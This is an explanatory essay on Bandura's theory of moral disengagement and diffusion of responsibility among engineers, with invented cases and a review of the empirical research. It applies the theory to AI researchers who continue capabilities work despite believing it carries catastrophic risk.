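# Moral disengagement and diffusion of responsibility among engineers in large organizations

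## Conscience and collective harm: the background

Some people who build advanced AI say publicly that it could kill everyone, and they keep building it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10% (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A month later, the company warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

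People were taking part in large-scale harm at work long before AI. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura described the people it took to sell cigarettes in the United States: chemists who found that ammonia speeds the body's absorption of nicotine, biotechnologists who engineered a tobacco seed with twice the nicotine, advertisers who targeted the young, film actors who were paid to smoke on screen, and trade officials who threatened sanctions against countries that kept American cigarettes out. Tobacco was then killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Presumably few of these people wanted anyone to die, and most of their jobs look unremarkable when considered individually.

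Bandura explains people's participation in collective harm by moral disengagement, in which they reinterpret their conduct so that they don't condemn themselves for violating their own standards. One form is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because others share in the act or could also step in. Other psychologists have emphasized obedience, or the way bystanders wait for each other to act. Understanding disengagement, though, requires an account of what conscience normally does.

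### How conscience restrains people

Bandura thought psychologists had spent too much effort on how people reason about morality and too little on how they behave. Most people can say that lying is wrong, but psychologists need to explain how knowing this stops anyone from lying.

In his account, young children behave well mostly because other people reward and punish them. As they grow up, they adopt standards of their own and begin to reward and punish themselves. For example, a manager might ask an accountant to backdate an invoice. Because she monitors what she is doing, she notices that the date she is about to type is false. She judges the act against her standards and the circumstances as she sees them, and concludes that it is forgery. She expects to think less of herself if she goes through with it, so she doesn't backdate the invoice.

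The accountant never has to feel guilty, because expecting to feel guilty is enough to prevent the act. A self-sanction, in this sense, is the guilt or loss of self-respect a person expects from breaking their own moral standards. People also do things because they expect to feel proud of them.

Bandura distinguishes between the power to refrain from harm and a more demanding "proactive" morality, in which people act against a wrong despite the personal consequences because they could not respect themselves otherwise. His example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who came upon the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, put his aircraft in the line of fire and told his gunner to shoot at fellow American soldiers if they tried to harm the villagers. The distinction matters for engineers because much of what they can do about a hazard, such as raising an alarm, withholding a signature or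 resigning, is proactive. A conscience that reliably stops engineers from doing harm directly may still be too weak to make them take these steps.

### Why the same person behaves differently in different places

Self-sanctions work only when they are activated, and activation can fail at each step in the sequence. The accountant might not notice the date, or she might notice it but regard it as "correcting the paperwork". She might see it as the manager's act, or decide that nobody loses by it. Bandura groups eight mechanisms of disengagement by whether they act on the conduct itself, the person's part in it, its effects, or the people who suffer those effects.

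Two people with the same moral standards can therefore behave quite differently, and so can one person at work and at home. Armies turn ordinary recruits into people who will kill, and Bandura argues that they do this by changing the meaning of killing, not the recruits' personalities or moral standards. He also reports that adolescents who differ in delinquency do not necessarily differ in the abstract values they profess, but do differ in how easily they disengage from them. This correlation doesn't by itself establish the direction of influence, but it is evidence against the common assumption that people who do harm must have worse principles than people who don't.

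People can reason their way into moral disengagement. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in the course notes *Moral Disengagement*, observes that reasoning plausibly plays a part in most of the eight mechanisms. Someone who persuades himself that his supervisor will answer for the result has worked through an argument, perhaps a careful one.

The theory of moral disengagement is difficult to apply because, from outside, a person who has disengaged a standard looks much like one who never held it, or one who has weighed the matter honestly and concluded that the work is right. All three carry on without visible guilt. Only the first fits the definition, which requires that the person's own standards would condemn the conduct if the person examined it honestly. Calm participation in something dangerous is therefore not by itself evidence of moral disengagement.

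### What a large engineering organization changes

If self-sanctions depend on people noticing what they are doing and what it leads to, a large organization makes it hard for self-sanctions to work, because managers divide the job. Bandura argues that each piece of a divided job can seem harmless, and that once the pieces become routine, people turn their attention from the morality of the whole to doing their own part efficiently.

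Since the 1970s, software engineers have built large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that hide their inner workings, so that a programmer can use or repair one part without understanding the others. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that engineers carry this habit over into how they think about responsibility. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the harms their systems might do. The engineers consistently acknowledged harms but nearly always placed the job of dealing with them outside their immediate team. One man who worked on general-purpose machine learning compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." Another had built a translation demo and left the problem of biased output to whichever client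 deployed it.

In a hierarchy, superiors draw up plans, people in the middle pass them down, and people at the bottom carry them out. Bandura holds that disengagement comes easiest to those in the middle, who neither made the decision nor see what it does. He draws on a 1974 experiment by Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann, a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies that compared people who relayed orders with people who executed them. Officials at the top can protect themselves by not asking questions whose answers they would have to act on.

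None of this makes people less diligent. Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and remarks that the most effective functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability for those effects. An engineer can conscientiously stay until midnight to get a component right and never ask what it is for.

Distance from the people affected can also weaken engineers' sense of responsibility and make it harder for them to grasp what they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the designers of automated decision systems, who decide, sometimes years in advance, how a machine will treat people they will rarely see. Uncertainty makes this worse. Engineers whose component might someday contribute to an accident, under some conditions, have no injured person to think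 about, and on most days the product works.

As a result, often nobody sees the whole system. Widder and Nafus describe this ignorance as situational. The engineers they interviewed could see harm clearly once they stepped outside their role as engineers. This is close to what Bandura's theory would predict, since they had moral standards that the job did not activate. But 27 interviews can't establish how common the pattern is, and what people tell an interviewer about their responsibilities may differ from what they do. Much of the study also concerns code that passes from one firm to another. The largest AI companies build and deploy their own products, so an engineer there may find it easier to see where the work ends up and harder to say that another company is responsible.

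Engineers can divide their work and still know who is responsible for a decision. Before a rocket launch, every station in turn says whether to go ahead, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A launch team is about as specialized as any group of engineers, but each specialist knows when the decision is theirs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI companies, uses this example to argue that each developer should state publicly who inside it can stop a system, rather than only recommend a delay, and which named person or body is responsible for the decision to deploy.

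### Feeling responsible, acting, and being responsible

Discussions of collective harm tend to conflate three questions: why the people involved feel so little responsibility, why they act as they do or fail to act, and whether they are in fact responsible. An invented case helps to separate these questions.

Ruth is one of forty engineers who work on a cheap gas heater. She tunes the burner valve. Her settings make the heater warmer, but they also make it give off more carbon monoxide in badly ventilated rooms, and some customers die.

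Suppose Ruth had read the test report on carbon monoxide, thought ventilation was another team's responsibility, and kept tuning without feeling much unease. She knew of the danger, her settings added to it, and she could have objected without much trouble, so it is hard to see why her calm should excuse her.

Now suppose that she read the same report and lay awake over it, but kept tuning because she needed the salary. Her feelings are quite different, yet her conduct is the same and the customers are no better off. A missing sense of responsibility doesn't explain her conduct here, because the self-sanction was fully active and her need for the salary outweighed it.

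Or suppose the test laboratory had falsified the report and Ruth had no way to find out. After the deaths, she can't forgive herself. Most people would understand the feeling and also tell her, correctly, that she was not to blame.

In another, less obvious version, Ruth feels as little as she did in the first, but a company rule requires the valve engineer to halt production when carbon monoxide passes a set limit. She halts it because she follows rules, and her conscience plays no part.

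Researchers can learn something about what people feel from interviews and surveys, but to learn why people act, they have to observe conduct and, ideally, vary the conditions to see whether it changes. Bandura's theory connects feeling and action by claiming that people do more harm *because* they have switched off the self-condemnation that would have held them back. This may well be true in many settings, but an experiment in which divided work makes people feel less guilty would not establish it, since the same people might have done the same thing even if they had felt guilty.

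Responsibility is a moral question that measurements of guilt or conduct cannot settle alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts share at least three conditions: the person must be causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over it; must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences; and must have been free to act otherwise. Each condition is open to dispute. For the knowledge condition, the encyclopedia discusses a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves. It spread far faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable because hardly anyone had experience with worms then, but a programmer who released one today could not offer the same excuse.

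Of the conditions for responsibility, the causal one is the hardest to apply in large organizations. When many people contribute to a result, it is difficult to say who should answer for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. According to the encyclopedia, this difficulty does not mean that nobody is responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

Responsibility can also mean either fault for an accident that has happened or what somebody in a given position ought to do beforehand. Nobody can yet be at fault for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so the question for AI researchers is what they owe to others now, including whether it is wrong to help create the risk.

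### Capabilities work and risk-aware researchers

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from work on making them safe. A clear example is pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The distinction is familiar enough in the field to appear in career advice. For *Anonymous advice*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it respected whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven people replied, and they disagreed.

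The boundary between safety and capabilities work is blurred in places, so a job title does not settle which kind of work a person does. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for the gains in general ability that safety research can produce as a side effect. Their examples include making a model more truthful and, depending on the preferences, teaching it what users prefer. They propose that safety researchers report how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety.

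A risk-aware researcher is an AI researcher who believes there is a substantial chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. "Substantial" has no agreed value, but one in ten is a reasonable threshold, partly because surveys use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Respondents had to assume that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task, so a respondent who doubted that this would happen soon, or at all, could give a high answer without being very worried.

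"Catastrophe" is also a broader term than "extinction". Nolan describes the 10 to 25% estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But the 2025 proposal quotes Amodei as describing the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive.

Someone can be risk-aware without doing capabilities work, and vice versa. Hubinger is plainly risk-aware, but his job is safety research. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose warning Hubinger was endorsing, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, and resigned. The puzzle applies most to people who share Coxon's belief but stay in jobs like the one he left. It is hard to tell from public statements how many there are. The 1,171 employees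 of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the text they signed gives no probability for what it calls "a real risk" that AI development outruns human control.

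## The eight mechanisms of moral disengagement

Bandura describes eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. Three concern the conduct, two concern the person's part in it, one concerns its effects, and two concern the victims. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer whose burner settings make a gas heater both warmer and more dangerous, could use all eight.

### The conduct

In *moral justification*, people portray harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose, so they can continue it out of a sense of duty. Bandura gives an example from the American gun industry. When sales of low-caliber guns stagnated, manufacturers turned to faster-firing pistols with larger magazines and higher-caliber bullets, and gunshot victims began to have more wounds and more severe ones. An executive of the industry's trade group said that a gun with more "stopping power" was a more effective weapon. Bandura interprets this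 as an attempt to justify the deadlier pistols as a means of self-protection.

*Euphemistic labeling* means giving harmful conduct a harmless or respectable name. Bandura reports that people in the nuclear power industry called an explosion an "energetic disassembly" and a reactor accident a "normal aberration". He also counts sentences that omit the person who acted as a form of euphemistic labeling. If Ruth writes in her test log that "the limit was exceeded", neither she nor anyone else who reads it has to picture her setting the valve.

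*Advantageous comparison* means comparing harmful conduct with something, usually something worse, that makes it look minor or even kind. Ruth might compare her heater with the charcoal that some of its buyers used to burn indoors, which poisoned more of them. Bandura also counts the gun executive's remark that his industry, like the fashion industry, encourages new products so that people will buy them. Fashion isn't worse than guns, but the comparison makes a new pistol sound like ordinary business.

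### The person's part in it

*Displacement of responsibility* is attributing one's conduct to an authority, who is then seen as responsible for it. Ruth's manager, for example, might tell her to leave the valve as it is and promise to take the blame if anything goes wrong. Bandura draws on Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the experimenter openly accepted full responsibility, but he points out that bosses seldom do this. They hint at what they want or leave it unspoken, and if the practice becomes public, they blame overzealous subordinates. An engineer may therefore attribute responsibility to a manager who never accepted it.

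In *diffusion of responsibility*, people feel less responsible because others are involved too. Bandura describes three sources of it: organizations divide labor, make decisions in groups, and act collectively, so each member can attribute any harm to the others. Suppose a committee of nine approves Ruth's settings by a show of hands. If someone later asks who decided, each member can truthfully say that the committee did. If Ruth had instead displaced responsibility onto her manager, she could at least name one person as responsible.

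### The effects and the victims

The sixth mechanism is *disregard or distortion of consequences*. People avoid thinking about harm by not finding out about it or by minimizing it, and if minimizing doesn't work, they try to discredit the evidence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent years disputing that nicotine is addictive and that smoking is a major contributor to lung cancer.

People can also do this without lying. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, cite experiments from the 1960s in which people who did something harmful easily recalled what they had heard about its benefits but were less able to recall its harmful effects. Ruth might read every letter from a customer whose flat is finally warm and never ask the hospitals for figures. Making her formally responsible for the valve might not help much.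 Bandura cites a 1970 study to argue that even people with a strong sense of personal responsibility show little restraint if they don't see the harm they inflict.

*Dehumanization* means seeing people as lacking human qualities such as feelings and hopes, or as having the qualities of animals. Bandura's examples are mostly from wars and prison camps, but he adds that bureaucracy and automation encourage people to deal with each other anonymously. Ruth may know her customers only as a rate of incidents per thousand heaters. This is a borderline case, because safety engineers need rates and can use them without forgetting the people involved. It becomes dehumanization only if Ruth stops thinking of the customers as people who can suffocate.

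In *attribution of blame*, the last of the eight mechanisms, people blame the victims for the harm. Ruth might say that the customers who died had blocked their air vents. Bandura also includes people's belief that circumstances forced them to act as they did, so an engineer who says that the competition leaves the company no choice is using this mechanism even though he blames no victim.

### How the mechanisms combine

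The eight mechanisms are easier to distinguish in theory than to measure separately. Bandura and colleagues gave 799 schoolchildren near Rome a questionnaire with four statements for each mechanism. The answers did not separate into eight clusters, or even four, so the researchers added them up into a single score.

In conversation, too, people move quickly from one mechanism to another. Bandura's most detailed case is an American arms dealer named Terpil, who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators through a blandly named company, Intercontinental Technology. Terpil said he was meeting "consumer needs". When he spoke about how his customers used the goods, he said, "I don't ever want to know that." When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms about supplying Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, he replied that the people who sold napalm at Dow Chemical probably felt no more responsible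 than he did.

*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) looked for the mechanisms in internal documents and public statements about research from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (used to make PVC plastic) and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. All but one of the mechanisms appeared in every industry. This is good evidence that companies produce many such arguments, but weaker evidence that the arguments ease anyone's conscience, because a company can publish a statement that none of its chemists believes.

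People also disengage gradually. According to Bandura, they begin with mildly harmful acts that they can tolerate with some discomfort. Repetition reduces their discomfort until they commit acts they would once have refused. He describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men in a gas chamber and took part in 126 executions. At first the guard would think about it after he got home, "and then, at last, it was just another job."

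### Why Bandura ranked some mechanisms above others

Bandura thought the three mechanisms that recast the conduct were, taken together, the most powerful. In his theory, people regulate themselves through pride as well as guilt. An engineer who puts the responsibility on his manager escapes the guilt but has no particular reason to be proud of the work. If he comes to believe that the work protects people, the moral standards that used to restrain him start to motivate him, and he will try to get better at the job and enjoy doing so. Bandura and colleagues write that a worthy purpose "engages self-approval in the service of harmful exploits".

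If this is right, an engineer who has displaced responsibility onto a manager has little reason to continue once the manager loses interest. But an engineer who believes in the work may continue without being asked, defend it outside the office and feel wronged if someone stops him.

The argument fits moral justification better than the other two mechanisms. Calling an explosion an "energetic disassembly" may keep people from thinking about it, but it is hard to imagine the phrase making anyone proud. There are exceptions, such as the gas chamber guard who called his extra pay for each execution money for "baby-sitting", but most euphemisms seem to work by hiding the act.

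Bandura supports the ranking mainly with this reasoning. In the study of Italian schoolchildren, justifying harm by a worthy purpose and vilifying the victims both seemed to be among the strongest contributors to bad behavior, but vilifying victims belongs to a different part of the scheme. The study also looked at fighting, lying and stealing among 10- to 15-year-olds, so its findings may not apply to engineers.

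### When the justification is true

Suppose Ruth's heater saves many more old people from the cold than it poisons. She is then right when she tells herself that she is protecting people. Her thought still fits the description of moral justification, and if she compares the heater with burning charcoal, she is also making an advantageous comparison. But it would be strange to conclude that something has gone wrong with her conscience.

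In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) object that Bandura's 2015 book on moral disengagement never explicitly defines it. As far as they can tell, he uses the term whenever someone breaks a moral principle and doesn't feel as bad about it as they should. But moral principles can conflict. Someone who lies to save a life breaks a principle about honesty for the sake of another principle, and may care about honesty as much as ever.

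Their opening example is Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. To protect people's privacy, he had to break the law and his own written promises. If a moral purpose for breaking a rule were enough for disengagement, both Snowden and an engineer who built the surveillance system to prevent terrorist attacks would be disengaged. The concept would then apply equally to the whistleblower and the people he exposed, and we would learn little about either by applying it.

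Questionnaires on moral disengagement can also count sincere moral judgments as excuses. In the Italian study, children scored as more disengaged if they agreed that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Alfred McAlister's 2001 article *Moral Disengagement* reported on a 15-question scale given to 128 secondary school students in the United States and Finland. Students with high scores tended strongly to support American and NATO military action in Iraq and Yugoslavia. They may have been excusing something they knew to be wrong, or they may have decided that intervention in Yugoslavia would save lives. The correlation can't distinguish the two. Dahl and Waltzer remark that hardly anybody would risk their self-respect by approving of the D-Day landings.

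They also dispute the motive Bandura proposes. He holds that people who make an exception to their standards need some way to protect their self-respect. But people also make exceptions for strangers in made-up stories, such as a man who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The people judging him have done nothing themselves, so they have no guilt to relieve. At least some of the time, then, people who approve of breaking a moral rule are simply saying what they think is right.

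None of this shows that moral disengagement doesn't happen. It does show that nobody can detect it from the content of a justification alone, any more than from a person's calm. A person is morally disengaged only if three conditions hold:

1. The person's own standards condemn the act, as it looks before the reinterpretation.
2. The reinterpretation removes the condemnation.
3. The person holds the reinterpretation because it brings relief, and not because the evidence supports it.

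Because of the first condition, observers can't use their own moral standards to judge whether someone is morally disengaged. A vegetarian may think deer hunting is terrible, but a hunter who has never seen anything wrong with it has no standard against hunting to disengage from.

The second excludes people who keep doing something despite a bad conscience. Dahl and Waltzer think there are many of them. In their research on whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five, even participants who judged it permissible often said they were torn. They also warn against relying on what people say in public. Bandura quotes tobacco executives who express no regret, but executives defending themselves against lawsuits would be unlikely to express regret even if they felt it.

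The third condition is the most important. It concerns what keeps the belief in place, so a belief that meets it can still be true. Suppose a man believes that his product saves lives because he finds the idea soothing, and he never checks. Even if he is right, he is disengaged, because honest reflection would have told him that he didn't know.

It is difficult to find out why someone believes something, but there are signs. A belief that rests on evidence tends to change when the evidence does. People who want the truth look for information that could prove them wrong, while people who want relief tend to avoid it, as Terpil did. If an engineer finds an argument convincing when it excuses her own work but weak when it excuses a stranger's, she probably believes it partly because it brings relief. Many beliefs rest on both evidence and a wish for relief, in which case disengagement is a matter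 of degree.

### Three engineers

Three invented engineers show how the conditions apply. The first designs the production process for a vaccine. She knows that a few of every million people who receive it will have a dangerous allergic reaction, and she would ordinarily be appalled at making a healthy child seriously ill. She doesn't feel guilty, because the disease would kill far more children than the vaccine harms. The first two conditions hold. The third fails, because she bases this belief on large trials and would have stopped if they had shown the opposite. She is therefore not morally disengaged, even though she has a moral justification and an advantageous comparison.

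The second engineer designs guidance systems for missiles. If he has always thought it right to arm his country, the first condition fails, and moral disengagement doesn't explain his work, even if the work is wrong. Suppose instead that he grew up believing it wrong to help kill civilians, and his employer now sells the missiles to a government that bombs cities. He says the missiles deter attacks and so save lives. Whether he is disengaged depends on how he came to think so. If he studied the wars in which such missiles appeared, and would resign if he found that they prolonged the fighting, he may be mistaken, but he isn't disengaged. If he first had the thought in the week the contract arrived, and has avoided the news from those cities ever since, he is probably disengaged.

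The case of Alvin York shows how hard it can be to identify moral disengagement. York was a conscientious objector who came to believe that God sometimes permits people to fight in wars, and he later won the Medal of Honor in the First World War. Bandura presents this as a case of moral justification. Dahl and Waltzer reply that York may have changed his mind about a difficult question. They note that he later criticized America's part in the war, which suggests that his conscience was still active. The first condition seems to hold for York, but the second is doubtful, and neither account settles the third.

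The third engineer's company builds a dangerous technology and says it must stay ahead of worse rivals. She believes it is wrong to expose strangers to a risk of death without their consent. But she also believes that if her company slowed down, a more reckless one would take the lead and the risk would grow. The second belief removes her guilt, and sometimes she feels that she is protecting people.

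Her reason could be sound, but it depends on four claims: that the rivals are close behind, that they are more reckless, that leading lets her company make the outcome safer, and that her work does more to secure the lead than to speed up the race. She may have good evidence for the first claim and almost none for the last. If she has checked each claim and can say what would make her leave, her case is much like the vaccine engineer's, though she has poorer data. If she can't say, or if she finds a new reason whenever an old one fails, her case is closer to disengagement.

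Suppose two companies are evenly matched, and the staff of each believe the other is more reckless. They can't both be right. This doesn't prove that either group is deceiving itself, since honest people with different information often disagree. But each engineer should notice that people at the other company find the same argument just as convincing, and ask whether her own confidence comes from anything they don't have.

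### Forecasts that one's harm prevents greater harm

In his discussion of advantageous comparison, Bandura says that people who justify violence by its results judge that nonviolent options won't work and predict that the harm they do will prevent more suffering than it causes. He calls such calculations "quite slippery" because the future is uncertain, human prediction is prone to bias, and the people who collect the information may already favor a policy. People also use violence against small threats because they expect these to grow, as in the "domino effect".

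He cites an experiment by Thomas Gilovich that shows how easily a forecast can be swayed. Participants had to say how the United States should respond to a totalitarian country's threat against a small nation. They favored intervention more when the crisis was presented as another Munich, where the democracies had appeased Hitler, than when it was presented as another Vietnam.

Bandura's most useful remark is that a preference for a harsh option often leads people to judge the threat to be grave, though they say they chose the option because the threat was grave. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) repeats the warning about slippery calculations but omits this remark.

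The warning only partly answers the objection that the theory turns any reason an observer dislikes into a symptom. It gives the third engineer good grounds to distrust her forecast, especially since her salary depends on it, but an unreliable forecast can still be honest. She can't avoid forecasting by quitting, either, because the belief that things would go no worse without her is also a prediction. The vaccine engineer predicts that her product will prevent more suffering than it causes, and nobody thinks she should stop. Bandura mentions that people devised the principles of just war to say when force is morally justified, so he presumably doesn't think every such argument is an excuse, but he gives no rule for telling which ones are.

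The remark about cause is stronger. If an engineer thinks the rivals are dangerous because she wants to keep building, her belief meets the third condition. That she believes it for this reason is a claim that could turn out to be false. The theory needs a claim of this kind, and Bandura had what he needed to make one, but researchers who count justifications in a questionnaire or a company's files haven't tested it. Dahl and Waltzer's objection therefore succeeds against much of how psychologists have measured moral disengagement, but not against the idea itself.

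### An early application to AI

By 2020 many companies and institutes had published ethical principles for AI, and critics complained that the principles had little effect on what developers did. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, attributed this partly to bounded ethicality, the mental limits and biases that keep people from acting on their own values. Hagendorff argued that people who wrote guidelines had ignored this problem and assumed that developers who knew the right principles would follow them. Hagendorff listed moral disengagement among these limits and biases, and argued that the complexity of AI systems makes it worse by spreading responsibility across many people.

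The paper's remedy is to cultivate developers' character. Four basic virtues (justice, honesty, responsibility and care) are meant to motivate developers, and two more are meant to help them overcome their limits. Fortitude is meant to help them withstand pressure from colleagues and bosses, and prudence to counter moral disengagement. Prudence here means understanding one's own mind well enough to admit that it is biased.

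The paper shows that people in AI ethics had taken up Bandura's theory before the present argument about catastrophic risk became so public. It is less useful as evidence, because its discussion of moral disengagement is one paragraph long and contains no case from an AI project. Hagendorff also accepts the view, which Dahl and Waltzer reject, that people mostly make moral judgments by intuition and reason afterwards to justify them. If Hagendorff is right, a developer's justification will usually start as a way to feel better about a decision already made. Disengagement would then be common but not universal, because people sometimes examine a reason they thought of afterwards and find it good, or drop it if it is bad.

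Moral disengagement also makes prudence hard to exercise, because a person who has successfully disengaged feels no discomfort that would prompt them to examine their conscience. Hagendorff recommends that developers discuss their choices with colleagues and invite criticism, which would help if the colleagues saw things differently. At a company where everyone's job depends on the same justification, an engineer would do better to ask someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

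## Does moral disengagement cause harmful conduct at work?

Bandura's theory predicts that people who excuse wrongdoing more readily do more of it. Psychologists have tested this on schoolchildren, business students, employees and prison staff, and it usually holds. It is much less clear that the excuses cause the wrongdoing, because people also have a reason to look for excuses after they have done something wrong.

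### Measuring disengagement

Psychologists can't observe moral disengagement directly, so they ask people how far they agree with various excuses. Bandura and colleagues, for example, asked Italian schoolchildren how far they agreed that taking someone's bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it".

Children who agreed with more of the excuses tended to be rated as more aggressive, but the strength of the link depended on who rated them. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. Among junior high school pupils, the correlation between disengagement and aggression was 0.36 when the children rated their own aggression, 0.29 when their classmates or mothers rated it, and only 0.06 when their teachers did. Some of the 0.36 probably reflects candor, since a child who will tell a researcher that hitting people is fine may also admit to hitting them, but candor can't explain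 the link with classmates' ratings.

Displacing or diffusing responsibility, the excuses most typical of large organizations, had one of the weakest correlations with delinquency (0.19, compared with 0.42 for recasting the conduct as harmless or worthy). This may not hold for engineers because, unlike 11-year-olds, they have managers and committees to blame.

Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, developed a questionnaire for adults. They started with 74 statements and kept eight, one for each mechanism. One statement is that taking credit for ideas "that were not your own is no big deal".

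Two tests of whether people's moral disengagement scores predicted what they did used invented dilemmas. In one, 304 MBA students imagined being a junior trader at a bank whose supervisor wants them to send a client a fax containing fraudulent information. Eighteen percent wrote that they would send it, and the odds of doing so roughly doubled with each extra point on the questionnaire's seven-point scale. In the other, undergraduates played a manager who had to either give up half of their own bonus or blame a subordinate for a $90,000 mistake, without knowing which subordinate had made it. Eleven percent blamed a subordinate, and the odds again roughly doubled with each point.

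The other two tests concerned real conduct. Undergraduates' moral disengagement scores correlated at 0.31 with how much cheating, lying and stealing they admitted to a month later. The best evidence comes from 141 employees in the southern United States. Their supervisors and coworkers reported how often they had seen the employees do things like falsify a receipt or take company property. The employees' scores correlated at 0.47 with the supervisors' reports and at 0.52 with the coworkers'.

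Across the four tests, the average correlation between disengagement and misconduct was 0.36 after correcting for measurement error, which is high for this field. The best personality predictor in an earlier review was Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, which averaged 0.27. Still, a correlation of 0.36 means that disengagement accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in misconduct.

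A high score may also just mean that someone has lax standards. A person who sees nothing wrong with taking credit for other people's ideas has no standard against it to disengage. Moore and colleagues found that high scorers were less prone to guilt, but that would be true both of people with lax standards and of people who talk themselves out of strict ones.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled the research on moral disengagement at work. They confirmed that employees with higher moral disengagement commit more misconduct. These employees also help less beyond their formal duties, perform their tasks less well, and are more likely to want to quit.

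The findings on performance and quitting fit poorly with Bandura's view that the most effective functionaries are those who no longer feel accountable for the effects of their work. If disengagement makes a bad job comfortable, the people who disengage most should want to stay. Perhaps bad workplaces produce both the excuses and the wish to leave, since Ogunfowora and colleagues found that disengagement correlated strongly with abusive supervision and office politics. Or perhaps the questionnaires mostly identify people who make excuses for everything, including poor work, and who have little in common with an engineer who works hard because he believes the product saves lives.

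The pooled results also don't support Bandura's view that moral justification is an especially powerful mechanism. Euphemistic labeling had stronger effects on misconduct, according to the meta-analysis's discussion, reposted online as Ogunfowora (2021).

### Executioners and their colleagues

*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff from penitentiaries in three Southern states: the teams that carry out executions, the support teams that comfort the condemned person and the victims' families, and guards who have no part in executions. Michael Osofsky had conducted 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*.

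The execution teams disengaged most. They gave more moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty, denied personal responsibility more, and were more likely to dehumanize the prisoners. The support teams rejected such statements most firmly, and the uninvolved guards came in between. Staff members' role in an execution therefore seems to matter more than how close they are to it. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* summarizes the result as disengagement rising with closeness to the execution, which is not quite accurate, because the support teams are closer to it than the uninvolved guards but disengaged less.

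Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how prisons divide the work of an execution. Five people strap the prisoner down, each responsible for one part of the body, such as the left leg or the head. One guard said of the death sentence, "It's not up to me to say yea or nay." Another man had been upset by his first execution but not by the next few. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said. His lack of reaction troubled him, so he hadn't disengaged completely.

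The comparison between the groups doesn't establish that the work requires or produces disengagement. Butterfill objects in *Moral Disengagement* that people who already believe in the death penalty may be more likely to become executioners. This is plausible, since most of the death-row staff in Osofsky's first 50 interviews worked there by choice, according to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*. Someone who has always thought that murderers deserve to die doesn't need moral disengagement to take part in an execution. One member of an execution team said he would stop if he felt it was against his morals and the Bible.

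Self-selection explains the change in the support teams less easily. Bandura reports that they reject the excuses at first but accept more of them as they take part in more executions. He attributes this to hearing victims' families describe how their relatives were murdered. But such accounts can also change someone's honest opinion of the death penalty, which is hard to distinguish from a self-protective change. The same pattern would also appear if the most troubled staff left early. Whatever the explanation, these staff took part first and accepted the excuses later, the reverse of the order the theory emphasizes.

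### Shared excuses in companies

Members of an execution team picked up the idea that they were only doing a job for the state from those around them. Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *The suspension of morality in organisations* that excuses can belong to an organization as well as to its individual members. To measure this, they asked workers about their employer rather than themselves. For example, they asked whether responsibilities in the organization "are often split up so that no one can be held accountable" for possible wrongdoing.

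In the first of their four studies, 301 British workers filled in the questionnaire, and 199 of them answered further questions ten months later. Workers who had thought their organization was more morally disengaged were more willing to do something unethical on its behalf, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this link remained after the researchers controlled for workers' own moral disengagement. The second study, also in Britain, followed workers over five months, and the third checked that the questionnaire worked in Italy.

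The fourth study covered 3,050 workers in 113 Italian companies. In companies where workers saw more disengagement, they were more willing to act unethically for the company (a correlation of 0.57) and more often kept silent about problems they had noticed (0.38). The correlations were weaker among colleagues in the same company, at 0.40 and 0.15.

These figures partly justify describing organizations as morally disengaged. Only 18% of the variation in how workers described their employer was between companies, and the rest was between colleagues at the same company.

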